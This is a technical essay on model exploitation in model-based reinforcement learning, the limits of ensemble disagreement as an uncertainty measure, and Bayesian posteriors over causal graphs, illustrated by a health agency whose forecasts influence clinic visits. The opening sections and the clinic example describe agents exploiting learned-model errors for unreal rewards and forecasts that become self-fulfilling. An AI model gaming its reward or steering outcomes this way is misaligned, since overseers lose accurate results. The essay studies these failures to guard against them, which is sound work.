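Model-based reinforcement learning trains an agent inside a learned dynamics model, which reduces the time and risk of training in the real world. *RENEW* (2026) describes the central weakness of this approach as model exploitation, in which the agent finds situations that the model predicts wrongly and earns rewards there that it would not get in reality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent actively searches for high predicted returns, so optimisation can turn a slight model error into a dangerous one.

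*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A true model $T$ and a learned model $T'$ are exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite ways:

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi),$$

where $J$ is expected return. The paper proves that on any sufficiently rich set of policies, two models either order all the policies identically or reverse at least one pair, leaving aside models in which every policy scores the same. Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also derives how far ahead an agent can plan before a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ becomes possible. With rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

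$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, in the probability that the two models give to any event. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the horizon is 11 steps. A clinic model without referrals predicts 150 visits after a forecast of 200, when the true average is 170. With a standard deviation of 15, that error alone makes $\delta$ about 0.5 and cuts the horizon to 2.4 steps. Designers who don't know about referrals can't calculate this, because $\delta$ depends on the true model.

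Researchers use disagreement among an ensemble's networks as a substitute for the model's unknown error. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) traces the idea through MOReL (2020), MOPO (2020) and COMBO (2021). MOReL discourages the agent from entering uncertain regions, while MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. Frauenknecht and colleagues stop a simulated run when disagreement passes a threshold, or when small errors have accumulated over many steps. With this method, a one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real movement and substantially outperformed a conventional controller. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the networks have enough capacity and that the ensemble is an unbiased estimator where disagreement is low, but the second assumption fails if the model omits a causal path.

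A disagreement penalty would still give the health agency some protection by discouraging unfamiliar forecasts such as 200, which frightened enough people to fill every appointment. If it kept forecasts within 10 of 120, an omitted path with a strength of 0.20 could move visits by at most two from their level at 120. But the penalty favours forecasts like the agency's past ones. If those averaged 140, it would pull new forecasts towards 140, the self-fulfilling forecast. It would also do little about the misrouted path through staffing, which moved the best forecast from 120 to 125, because both are ordinary forecasts on which the members agree, so the penalty hardly affects the choice between them.

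Ensemble members also don't always disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, note that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training data. In their tests on car aerodynamics, a five-member ensemble generally disagreed more where its errors were larger, which makes disagreement useful for deciding what to check. But *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when actions came from the policy used for the task and only 0.027 when actions were random. Disagreement may therefore be least informative when an optimiser tries unusual forecasts.

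### Uncertainty within a graph and between graphs

Statisticians distinguished structure from parameters long before these methods existed. Draper's *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995) divides a model into structural assumptions and the parameters those assumptions require. Analysts commonly search the data for the best structure and then proceed as if they had known it all along, which makes their conclusions overconfident. Draper's structures include the form of a curve and the distribution of errors, but the same reasoning applies to causal graphs.

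Let $q$ be the retained influence and $G$ the causal graph. Given the data, the law of total variance splits the uncertainty about $q$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_G[\mathrm{Var}(q \mid G)]}_{\text{within graphs}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_G(\mathbb{E}[q \mid G])}_{\text{between graphs}}.$$

Suppose there is a probability of 0.1 that the path through referrals exists. If it does, its strength is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and if it doesn't, $q$ is zero. Then

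$$\text{within} = 0.1 \times 0.05^2 = 0.00025, \qquad \text{between} = 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.20^2 = 0.0036.$$

About 94% of the variance is structural. An ensemble whose members all lack the path gives a variance of zero, so it misses both the structural and the parameter variance. An ensemble whose members all contain the path gives $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, which leaves out the 90% chance that the path doesn't exist.

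The total variance is a crude summary. The average of $q$ is 0.02, but neither graph makes that value likely, because the retained influence is either zero or near 0.20.

Draper's main example shows how ignoring uncertainty about structure can make a forecast overconfident. In 1980, a working group of 43 people at Stanford University forecast the price of oil with ten economic models under 12 scenarios. Under the scenario that the group called a plausible median, the models averaged about $39 a barrel for 1986, with implied 90% limits of $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. The forecast range had reflected only the disagreement between models. Draper repeated the exercise with all 12 scenarios and an allowance for random error, and obtained a variance of 895, of which 354 came from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between models within a scenario, and 178 from random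 error. The wider distribution was an improvement, but it still gave only a 1% chance of a price below about $14.

### Where a path can go missing

In the simplest case, the architecture excludes the path. If the part of the network that predicts visits receives only alarm and staffing, its output doesn't change with the forecast when those two are held fixed. This is true for any weights, and therefore for every member of an ensemble and any posterior over weights. Draper invokes Cromwell's rule, the principle that a possibility with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability.

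Sharing parts of a network limits disagreement in a similar way. The Robotic World Model is a learned simulator for legged robots, and its later version estimates uncertainty from five output heads on one shared network. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found that 89% of each ensemble member's parameters were shared by all members, so the heads could disagree only about information that the shared part carried. For predictions one step ahead, the released model's squared error was 174 times what the spread implied. Five fully independent models were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps but still far too confident. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which made the same comparison, explains that independence is not enough because the spread across members estimates at most parameter uncertainty and cannot estimate errors that arise because the model itself is inadequate.

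Suppose instead that the networks are independent and receive the forecast directly, but nobody recorded referrals. If past forecasts varied for unrelated reasons, every network can learn the extra 0.20 as a direct effect of the forecast, and all of them may predict visits accurately. Their accuracy and agreement don't show that the effect travels through referrals, so a cut that removes only named paths doesn't remove it.

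The unmeasured variable also raises the estimate of chance variation. If the number of referrals varies with a standard deviation of 10 for reasons unrelated to the forecast, and half of all referrals lead to a visit, this adds $5^2 = 25$ to the variance of visits. Every member then predicts a noise variance of 250 instead of 225. The ensemble counts the extra 25 as aleatoric, although a column of referral counts would explain it. Gillis and Trappenberg point out more generally that the same variation can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the inputs and the class of models.

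The third possibility is a dense network that could represent the path but learns almost no response to the forecast. A single coefficient, $\beta$, is enough to show how this happens. Let $\beta$ be the effect of the forecast on visits beyond its effects through alarm and staffing, with a true value of 0.20. The agency has $n = 100$ weekly records. The forecast mostly followed the other inputs and departed from what they predict with a standard deviation of only $s = 1$. Visits vary by 15 around their average. To avoid fitting noise, training adds a penalty $\lambda\beta^2$ to the squared error, a common form of regularisation. The estimate is then, on average,

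$$\beta \times \frac{ns^2}{ns^2+\lambda} = 0.20 \times \frac{100}{100+1900} = 0.01 \quad\text{for } \lambda = 1900.$$

The methods differ greatly in the uncertainty they attach to this estimate:

| Method | Average estimate of $\beta$ | Standard deviation it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without a penalty | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Ensemble with different random starts | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ensemble with bootstrap samples | 0.01 | 0.075 |
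| Exact Bayesian posterior with the equivalent prior | 0.01 | 0.34 |

The regression without a penalty shows that the records contain almost no information about $\beta$. Every random start leads to the same estimate because the penalised error has a single minimum. The estimate varies a little between bootstrap samples, but the penalty shrinks that variation along with the estimate. Members of a deep network ensemble would differ more because their error has many minima, but the same penalty pulls all of them towards a weak response.

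The Bayesian posterior does much better. Its standard deviation of 0.34 is almost the same as the prior's, which correctly reflects how little information the data provide, and the true value lies well within its range. A posterior over parameters can therefore account for an influence path that the architecture allows but the data leave undetermined. But exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for large networks, and Gillis and Trappenberg cite work showing that approximations that take little compute often differ substantially from the exact posterior.

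Regularisation can also exaggerate the forecast's effect if the forecast never varied independently of the other inputs. The agency in the earlier example always published $F = 2X$, where $X$ is the number of visits not caused by the forecast. The true equation is $Y = X + 0.5F$, but any coefficients $a$ on $X$ and $b$ on $F$ fit the records equally well if $a + 2b = 2$. With a very small penalty on $a^2 + b^2$, every ensemble member reaches $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.8$, whatever its random start. The members' estimates of the forecast's effect are therefore identical, but 60% too large.

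### Errors that every member shares

A little algebra shows why agreement is weak evidence. Suppose member $j$ of an ensemble of $J$ estimates the retained influence as $q + c + u_j$, where $c$ is an error common to all the members and the $u_j$ are independent errors with variance $\sigma_u^2$. Measuring disagreement means subtracting the ensemble's average from each member, which removes $c$:

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{J}\right)\sigma_u^2, \qquad \text{expected squared error of the average} = c^2 + \tfrac{\sigma_u^2}{J}.$$

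Suppose five ensemble members all miss a path with a strength of 0.20, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. Their typical disagreement is then 0.018, while their average is wrong by about 0.20. Adding members reduces only the part of the average's error that comes from individual errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a more general version of this result for panels of automated judges and concludes that disagreement cannot identify a common error without an external reference or further assumptions.

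Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that standard estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete. They split a model's expected loss into irreducible noise, bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average model that the training procedure would produce over many datasets and random starts. Ensembles and approximate posteriors estimate parts of the variance but not the bias. This omission matters even if the architecture can represent the truth exactly, because regularisation and limited data still create bias. A network that also learns a noise variance tends to treat this bias as noise and so overestimate aleatoric uncertainty.

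Their demonstration uses a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and flattens out on the right, where the noise is large. A deep ensemble failed to recover the oscillations. All its members were wrong there, yet its epistemic estimate stayed low and its aleatoric estimate was too high. They also compared a ten-member ensemble with a reference made by training ten networks on each of 20 fresh datasets. The ensemble captured the variation due to random starts but not the variation due to the data, so it underestimated the uncertainty. They found the same problems on a real regression dataset and with other methods. Bootstrap ensembles also underestimated the total.

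Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data help with an influence path only if they include forecasts that varied in ways the training forecasts did not. For the agency that always published $2X$, the wrong coefficients would fit held-out weeks from the same records as well as the right ones would.

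Ensemble members can agree because of their architecture, even without a shared trunk. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested networks that pass information between connected points, such as neighbouring places on a road map. The connections in these graphs are input data and do not represent causal relationships. Across eight datasets, independently trained members converged on nearly the same predictions, which the paper calls epistemic collapse. For classification, ensembles raised the likelihood of test labels by less than 1% over a single network, compared with about 20% in well-known image-recognition studies. On a road-traffic dataset, the ensemble's probabilistic predictions scored worse than a baseline that gave the same distribution for every location, while a Bayesian graph neural network beat that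 baseline.

The members had not settled on the same weights, since averaging their weights into one network generally made it worse. Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement partly to smoothing, because these architectures favour similar predictions at neighbouring points. When the members fit the known points exactly, they prove that

$$\text{total epistemic variance} \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}.$$

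Here $\rho$ limits how much predictions change between neighbours on average, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least change needed to fit the known points, and $\lambda_U$ is larger when the other points are better connected to the known ones. If the architecture allows little more change than is needed to fit the data, the members must make nearly the same predictions, whether or not those smooth predictions are right.

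Shared errors also arise in models of how people respond, which a forecasting agency would need. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate people's answers to questions and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all the simulators. Disagreement among the simulators still helped predict errors, and did so better for estimated differences than for absolute levels. This is mildly encouraging, because retained influence is a difference between visits after one forecast and visits after another. But keeping only the 80% of comparisons with the least disagreement reduced the share of invalid results only from 63.7% to 54.8%.

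### What disagreement does detect

An advantage of an ensemble without an explicit causal graph is that it doesn't depend on designers drawing the graph correctly. If the agency had varied its forecasts at random, dense networks could learn the total effect of forecasts on visits through every mediator, including referrals that no designer had thought of. That would reveal influence that a hand-drawn graph leaves out, but the designers would still need to know which paths carry it before they could cut some and keep others.

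Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, also make a theoretical case that ensembles capture most of the uncertainty about parameters. They prove that a bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty as data accumulate, then split the estimate into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to random training. In their experiments, random training accounted for the larger part, and deep ensembles captured it. This is more favourable to ensembles than the results of Jiménez and colleagues, but both papers find that a deep ensemble measures only the randomness of training. Jain and Bates also assume a well-specified model, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution. Under that assumption, epistemic uncertainty shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. If the model excludes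 a causal path, uncertainty about its parameters can shrink just as much, but the error from the missing path remains.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use ensemble disagreement as a proxy for differences in causal structure. They train ensembles to reconstruct states and actions and to predict transitions and rewards. When choosing the sequence of training tasks for an agent, their method gives priority to tasks on which the ensemble members disagree, as long as the agent can make progress on them. In a simple navigation task, where the score used only disagreement about transitions, agents reached a return of 6.17, against 5.6 for the best earlier method. In a walking task that included many impossible courses, their agents did better midway through training but finished behind the earlier method, at about 102 against 124.

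To check the proxy, Cho and colleagues trained ensembles on a simulated block-moving task and then measured disagreement on three variants with larger blocks, stronger actions and larger rewards. Disagreement about states, actions and transitions rose steadily across the variants. All three variants change the size of a quantity without adding or removing an arrow in the causal graph. The test therefore shows that disagreement responds to unfamiliar values, but not whether it would respond to a new causal path.

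Disagreement about rewards showed no clear trend. The paper's explanation is that rewards were sparse and actions were random. Another possible reason is that, once training is over, disagreement depends only on the inputs, here the state and the action. Multiplying the rewards by four changes neither, so it cannot change how much the ensemble members disagree.

The same limit applies to the clinics. Suppose family doctors don't start referring more patients after high forecasts until next winter. If forecasts, alarm and staffing stay in their usual ranges, the ensemble members will disagree about visits no more than before. The new causal path would show up only in their errors, when the agency compares predicted visits with actual ones.

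## How a posterior over causal graphs is computed

If every member of an ensemble lacks the path through referrals, their disagreement can't reveal it. Bayesian causal discovery treats the causal graph as unknown and computes a posterior over graphs with and without the path.

### From prior to posterior

Let $G$ be a causal graph, $\phi$ its parameters (the strengths of the arrows and the noise variances) and $D$ the records. Bayes' rule gives a joint posterior over graph and parameters:

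$$P(G,\phi \mid D) \propto P(D \mid G,\phi)\,P(\phi \mid G)\,P(G).$$

Integrating over the parameters leaves the graph posterior:

$$P(G \mid D) \propto P(G)\,\underbrace{\int P(D \mid G,\phi)\,P(\phi \mid G)\,d\phi}_{\text{marginal likelihood}}.$$

The marginal likelihood of a graph is the probability of the records under that graph, averaged over the prior on its parameters. A graph with an extra arrow can always fit the records at least as well as the graph without it, because the arrow's strength can be zero. But most other strengths fit worse and lower the average, so the extra arrow raises the marginal likelihood only if it improves the fit enough to offset this.

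Each draw from the joint posterior is a complete world model with its own graph and strengths. Designers who plan to cut only the path through alarm can calculate the retained influence in every draw. In the earlier example, that influence would be zero in about nine draws in ten and near 0.20 in the rest.

Most methods consider only directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* that a uniform prior over DAGs puts almost all of its probability on graphs with many arrows. A common alternative gives each arrow a small probability of its own, say 0.1. A path through one mediator needs two arrows, so its prior probability is then 0.01, and for a path through two mediators it is 0.001. If ten separate mediators could each carry an effect, the prior probability that at least one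 does is $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.10$.

The prior over parameters can favour one direction of an arrow even when the records fit both directions equally well. The graphs $A \to B \to C$ and $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ imply the same independences, so observational records from a linear Gaussian model cannot distinguish them. Nazari, Arashi and Sadeghkhani (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation*, found that under their prior the log marginal likelihoods of such graphs differed by up to 29, which means the marginal likelihoods differed by a factor of up to several trillion. They acknowledge this as a limitation. The older BGe score gives equivalent graphs equal marginal likelihoods, but it recovered fewer arrows in their simulations.

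### Too many graphs to list

Turning these proportions into probabilities requires summing over all graphs. There are 25 DAGs on three variables, 543 on four, 29,281 on five, 3,781,503 on six and about $4 \times 10^{18}$ on ten. Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery*, treat the exact posterior as infeasible to compute beyond six variables. Some exact algorithms handle more variables by using the fact that the usual scores are products, with one factor for each variable given its parents. According to Nikzad and colleagues, such algorithms are feasible up to about 20 variables.

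Knowing the order of events in time makes the search much easier. Suppose the agency records five variables every week and each effect takes one week. Arrows can then run only from this week's five variables to next week's five, which leaves 25 possible arrows and $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, graphs on the ten variables. None of these graphs can contain a loop, so designers can choose the parents of each variable separately. If the prior is also a product over variables, they only need to score $2^5 = 32$ possible sets of parents for each of next week's five variables, or 160 sets in all.

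Knowing the order of the variables within a single period helps in the same way. *Restricted Search Space Graph MCMC via Birth-Death Processes* (2026) describes how a known order leaves only $p(p-1)/2$ possible arrows among $p$ variables, so the task is to select which earlier variables belong in each equation. In the clinic case, the order might be forecast, then alarm and staffing, then visits.

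The order has to be right, however. If parents hear the forecast on Monday and visit a clinic on Wednesday, a model of weekly totals that allows only arrows from one week to the next excludes the forecast's effect on that visit. The true graph then has a prior probability of zero, so by Cromwell's rule no data can raise its posterior probability above zero.

### A single arrow

Data can be slow to settle whether an arrow belongs in a causal graph, as the arithmetic for a single arrow shows. Suppose nobody recorded referrals, so that their effect would appear as a direct arrow from forecast to visits. The designers compare a graph that has this arrow with one that doesn't, and give the two even prior odds.

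The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the log marginal likelihood by the log-likelihood at the best parameter values minus $\tfrac12 \ln n$ for each parameter, where $n$ is the number of records. In a linear Gaussian model, the gain in fit from an extra arrow depends on the partial correlation $r$, which is the correlation between forecast and visits that remains after accounting for the other parents of visits. The log of the ratio $B$ between the two marginal likelihoods is then

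$$\ln B \approx -\frac{n}{2}\ln(1-r^2) - \frac12 \ln n, \qquad P(\text{arrow} \mid D) = \frac{B}{1+B}.$$

The omitted effect has a strength of 0.20, and visits have a standard deviation of 15. If the part of past forecasts not predicted by the other inputs has a standard deviation of about 7.5, then $r$ is about $0.20 \times 7.5 / 15 = 0.1$.

| Records | $\ln B$ | Probability of the arrow |
|---|---|---|
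| 100 | −1.80 | 0.14 |
| 200 | −1.64 | 0.16 |
| 645 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 6.25 | 0.998 |

Although the arrow is real, the first hundred records lower its probability from 0.5 to 0.14. The effect explains only 1% of the remaining variance in visits, so at first the penalty for an extra parameter grows faster than the evidence for the arrow. The probability returns to 0.5 after about 645 records, which take more than 12 years to collect at one a week. If the prior probability is 0.1 instead of 0.5, it takes about 1,140 records to reach 0.5.

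The table assumes that the correlation in the sample equals the true one. With 200 records, the sample value could easily fall anywhere between 0.03 and 0.17, and the probability of the arrow would then range from 0.07 to 0.57. In the earlier example of a penalised regression, forecasts departed from the other inputs by a standard deviation of only 1. That makes $r$ about 0.013, so reaching even odds would take about 62,000 weekly records, or nearly 1,200 years.

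BIC is a rough approximation in small samples because it ignores the details of the prior over strengths. More careful approximations to the integral can be very accurate. When Nazari and colleagues compared their approximation with an exact calculation on 15 variables, the arrow probabilities differed by 0.0003 on average and by 0.03 at most.

A common summary of a graph posterior keeps only the arrows with a probability above one half, so it would delete an arrow with a probability of 0.16. *Bayesian causal discovery* (2025) proves, for a class of linear models, that Bayesian methods are optimal for detecting arrows in a Neyman–Pearson framework, which limits one kind of error while minimising the other. Designers of a path-cutting objective would want to miss few arrows and could tolerate many false ones, since cutting an arrow that doesn't exist usually does little harm. They should therefore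 set their threshold far below one half.

### Approximating the posterior

With many uncertain arrows and no known order, researchers rely on approximations. The main ones differ in what they give the user:

| Method | First published | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Structure MCMC | 1995 | A long sequence of graphs, each a small change from the last |
| Bootstrap | 1999 | One best-scoring graph for each resampled dataset |
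| BCD Nets | 2021 | A fitted distribution over orderings, strengths and noise variances |
| DiBS | 2021 | A fixed number of graphs, with or without parameters |
| DAG-GFlowNet | 2022 | A trained network that builds new graphs on demand |

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves from graph to graph and visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. At every step, structure MCMC proposes to add, delete or reverse one arrow in the current graph $G$. If proposals in both directions are equally likely, it accepts the new graph $G'$ with probability $\min\{1, P(G' \mid D)/P(G \mid D)\}$. The unknown sum over all graphs cancels out of this ratio.

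In the single-arrow example with 200 records, the graph with the arrow is 0.19 times as probable as the graph without it. A chain that moves between the two graphs accepts every proposal to delete the arrow and 19% of proposals to add it. It therefore spends $0.19/1.19 = 0.16$ of its time at the graph with the arrow, which is that graph's posterior probability.

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that single-arrow moves can have difficulty crossing between two very different graphs when both are probable. If alarm alone or referrals alone could account for the surge in visits, a chain that starts at the graph with only the alarm arrow must pass through a graph with both arrows or neither to reach the other, and it may rarely accept either step. Order MCMC, introduced in 2003, instead moves between orderings of the variables and adds up the scores of all parent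 sets that each ordering permits. It is biased towards graphs with few arrows, because they fit more orderings. Partition MCMC, from 2017, groups variables in a way that removes this bias, as *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data* (2025) describes.

Chains can reach equally good scores while all missing the same graphs, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee that they have explored enough. In simulations by Nazari and colleagues, independent chains agreed almost perfectly on the scores of their graphs at both 20 and 40 variables. But for the arrows that the researchers tracked, a run of 6,000 steps gave about as much information as one independent sample at 20 variables and effectively none at 40.

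BCD Nets, by Cundy, Grover and Ermon, replaces the random walk with variational inference, which chooses the member of a convenient family of distributions that is closest to the posterior. Subramanian, Annadani and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Variable Models for Bayesian Causal Discovery*, summarise its construction. The method writes the table of arrow strengths as

$$W = (P L P^{\mathsf T})^{\mathsf T},$$

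where $P$ is a permutation that sets the order of the variables and $L$ has non-zero entries only below its diagonal. Every draw is therefore acyclic. DiBS, by Lorch and colleagues, represents graphs by continuous variables and moves a set of candidate graphs, called particles, towards high posterior probability while a repelling force keeps them apart. It discourages loops with a penalty and doesn't rule them out by construction.

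Variational methods can omit improbable graphs with little effect on the training objective. Suppose the exact posterior gives a total probability of 0.02 to graphs with a path through referrals. If an approximation omits all of these graphs and preserves the relative probabilities of the others, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior, the measure these methods usually minimise, is only $-\ln 0.98 \approx 0.02$.

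A fixed number of particles can also miss improbable paths. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues ran DiBS with 50 particles. Even with 50 independent draws from the exact posterior, all of them would miss a path with a probability of 0.01 about 61% of the time.

GFlowNets (generative flow networks) build a graph step by step. DAG-GFlowNet, by Tristan Deleu and colleagues, starts with no arrows, and at each step it either adds one or stops. Researchers train it so that the probability of stopping at a graph $G$ is proportional to a reward, here $P(D \mid G)\,P(G)$. The training objective must account for the different orders in which the same graph can be built (six for a graph with three arrows). Later versions also sample the parameters. Yoshua Bengio, whose proposal for a disinterested predictor relies on an approximate posterior, has worked on these methods too. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023)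 argue in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that GFlowNets suit problems in which MCMC could take exponentially long to move between distant groups of probable graphs.

The evidence for this advantage is mixed. *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) describes GFlowNets as often exploring the posterior much faster than MCMC while keeping the samples diverse. Nikzad and colleagues tested DAG-GFlowNet against exact probabilities on small networks and found it generally unreliable, though reasonable in some runs on one network. Their own structure MCMC program, Gibby, soon came close to the best accuracy possible for its number of samples. An established partition MCMC program improved steadily on only one of the networks. Gibby also ran about 200 times faster than an earlier algorithm for the same chain on a network of 441 variables. These tests used discrete data and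 the original 2022 GFlowNet, so they don't establish how newer versions perform.

The simplest method is the bootstrap, which finds the best graph for each of many resamples of the data and counts how often each arrow appears. This frequency measures how stable the search is, which can differ from the posterior probability. With BIC and a sample correlation of 0.1, the arrow from forecast to visits would appear in about 19% of resamples of 200 records, close to its posterior probability of 16%. With 2,000 records, the frequency would be about 96% and the posterior probability 99.8%. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues used a version that weights each graph by its posterior score. This corrects the weights but can't add graphs that the search never found.

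### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods are amortised, meaning that they train a neural network on many synthetic datasets whose true graphs are known, then use it to estimate the posterior for a new dataset without a fresh search. *DCD-PFN* (2026) trains such a network to give high probability to the true graphs, and *DAG-FM* (2026) produces either sampled graphs or the single most probable one. The single graph would do little to guard against an omitted path, because it leaves out every alternative graph.

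The synthetic datasets act as the prior. If none of them contains anything like a public that reacts to forecasts, the network has not been trained on that possibility, even if its output format allows an arrow from forecasts to public behaviour. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) uses an intermediate approach that optimises a separate graph posterior for each new dataset.

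*Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) uses a network that predicts the result of an intervention directly, averaged over the graphs that might be true, without inferring the graphs themselves. The health agency could use it to estimate the distribution of visits after a forecast of 200. But like a dense network trained on randomly varied forecasts, it gives only the total effect over all paths.

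In the first clinic example, a frightening forecast was rewarded because it made demand more predictable. The calculation for a single arrow assumes constant noise and tests only for a change in the average, so it would not detect a forecast that changed only the variance of visits. *Moment Matters* (Chikahara, 2026) infers a posterior over two graphs, one for causes of the mean and one for causes of the variance. Its theory assumes Gaussian noise, nonlinear effects on the mean, a single ordering of variables that fits both graphs, and no hidden common causes.

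### The probability of a path

A cut depends on whether a whole path exists, so designers need more than a list of probabilities for single arrows. The probability of an influence path from $F$ to $Y$ is the total probability of the graphs that contain one. With $S$ sampled graphs, it is approximately the fraction that contain one:

$$P(F \rightsquigarrow Y \mid D) = \sum_{G} P(G \mid D)\,\mathbf{1}[F \rightsquigarrow Y \text{ in } G] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}[F \rightsquigarrow Y \text{ in } G_s].$$

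Multiplying the probabilities of the arrows in a path generally gives the wrong probability for the path. Suppose the records show that referrals ($M$) are correlated with both forecasts ($F$) and visits ($Y$), but the designers don't know the order of events. Three graphs might each have a probability of 1/3: $F \to M \to Y$, $F \leftarrow M \to Y$ and $F \leftarrow M \leftarrow Y$. The arrow $F \to M$ has a probability of 1/3 and the arrow $M \to Y$ has a probability of 2/3, so the product is 2/9. The path $F \to M \to Y$ exists only in the first graph, so its probability is 1/3.

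Multiplying the posterior probabilities of the arrows on a path gives the correct probability for the whole path if the order of the variables is known, the records are complete, and the score and prior are products over variables. Under these conditions, the parents of different variables are independent in the posterior, and each arrow on a path points into a different variable.

Even then, designers can't treat separate paths as independent. Suppose the forecast certainly affects both alarm and referrals, but these two move together so closely that the records barely show which of them drives visits:

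| Mediators that affect visits | Probability |
|---|---|
| Alarm only | 0.45 |
| Referrals only | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.02 |

Each of the two paths has a probability of 0.53. Treating them as independent gives a probability of $1 - 0.47^2 = 0.78$ that at least one exists, but the correct figure is 0.98. It also gives a probability of 0.28 that both exist, but the correct figure is 0.08. An agency that relied on the separate figures would underestimate the chance that its forecasts influence visits at all.

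An approximate posterior needs to preserve these dependences between arrows. Gonzalez-Soto, Feliciano-Avelino and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Structure Learning*, store one belief for each possible arrow and rely on experts for a partial order of the variables. Separate beliefs are easy to update and interpret, but they can't represent "alarm or referrals, but probably not both". *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (2026) allows either independent arrows or a joint distribution. Zinage (2026), in *SVI-DAG*, models dependence between arrows with normalizing flows, which transform a simple distribution into a complicated one.

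### Testing an approximate posterior

Researchers usually test a method on synthetic data and compare its sampled graphs with the graph that generated the data. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested whether this comparison shows how good the approximate posterior is. They compared five methods on eight standard metrics, using linear models with five variables, few enough that the exact posterior can be calculated. They generated 20 datasets and ran each method from three random initialisations per dataset. They measured how far each approximation was from the exact posterior and checked whether the standard metrics ranked the methods in the same order as these distances.

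With only five records, the metrics for graphs had little or no correlation with distance from the exact posterior, and the exact posterior scored worse than some of the approximations. With 100 records, rankings by the metrics agreed much better with rankings by that distance, though less so where several graphs explained the data equally well. None of the methods closely matched the exact posterior.

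The metrics reward closeness to one true graph, while a correct posterior spreads its probability when the data leave several graphs plausible. A common metric is the expected structural Hamming distance, which is the average number of arrows one must add, delete or reverse to turn a sampled graph into the true one. In an example by Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, a correct but spread-out posterior has an expected distance of 0.5, while an incorrect one that happens to put more probability on the true graph scores better, at 0.25.

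Choosing methods by their average distance favours omitting any arrow with a probability below one half, which is a serious problem when the arrow is improbable but dangerous. For example, if the correct probability of an arrow is 0.02, a method that reports 0.02 has an average distance of $2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 \approx 0.039$ on this arrow, while a method that always omits it has an average distance of only 0.02.

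*An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) applies the Brier score to the frequencies of arrows. This score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the arrow exists and 0 if it doesn't. It is a proper scoring rule, so the correct probability gives the lowest average score, but the difference can be small. If the correct probability is 0.02, reporting 0.02 gives an average score of 0.0196 and reporting zero gives 0.0200. This difference would be hard to notice in a test with thousands of other arrows. A logarithmic score would give a reported zero an infinite penalty whenever the arrow turned out to exist.

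Calibration results show that real arrows do go missing in this way. Nazari and colleagues compared their method's probabilities with the true arrows in twelve random graphs of 25 variables. They found that about 94% of the 109 arrows given a probability above 0.8 existed, and they concluded that near-certain and near-absent arrows can be trusted. But 1.8% of the 7,046 possible arrows given a probability below 0.2 also existed. That is about 127 real arrows, more than the roughly 102 in the group above 0.8. The average probability in the low group rounded to zero, so well-calibrated probabilities would have implied at most about 35 real arrows. A miss rate of 1.8% may be acceptable to someone looking for the main causes of a disease, but with a path-cutting objective, each missed arrow could be part of an omitted path.

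Results on real data are harder to judge because the true graph is unknown. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) checked the probabilities of arrows among 521 genes by comparing results across subsets of the data. This can expose unstable conclusions, but a method that misses the same weak arrow in every subset would still look consistent.

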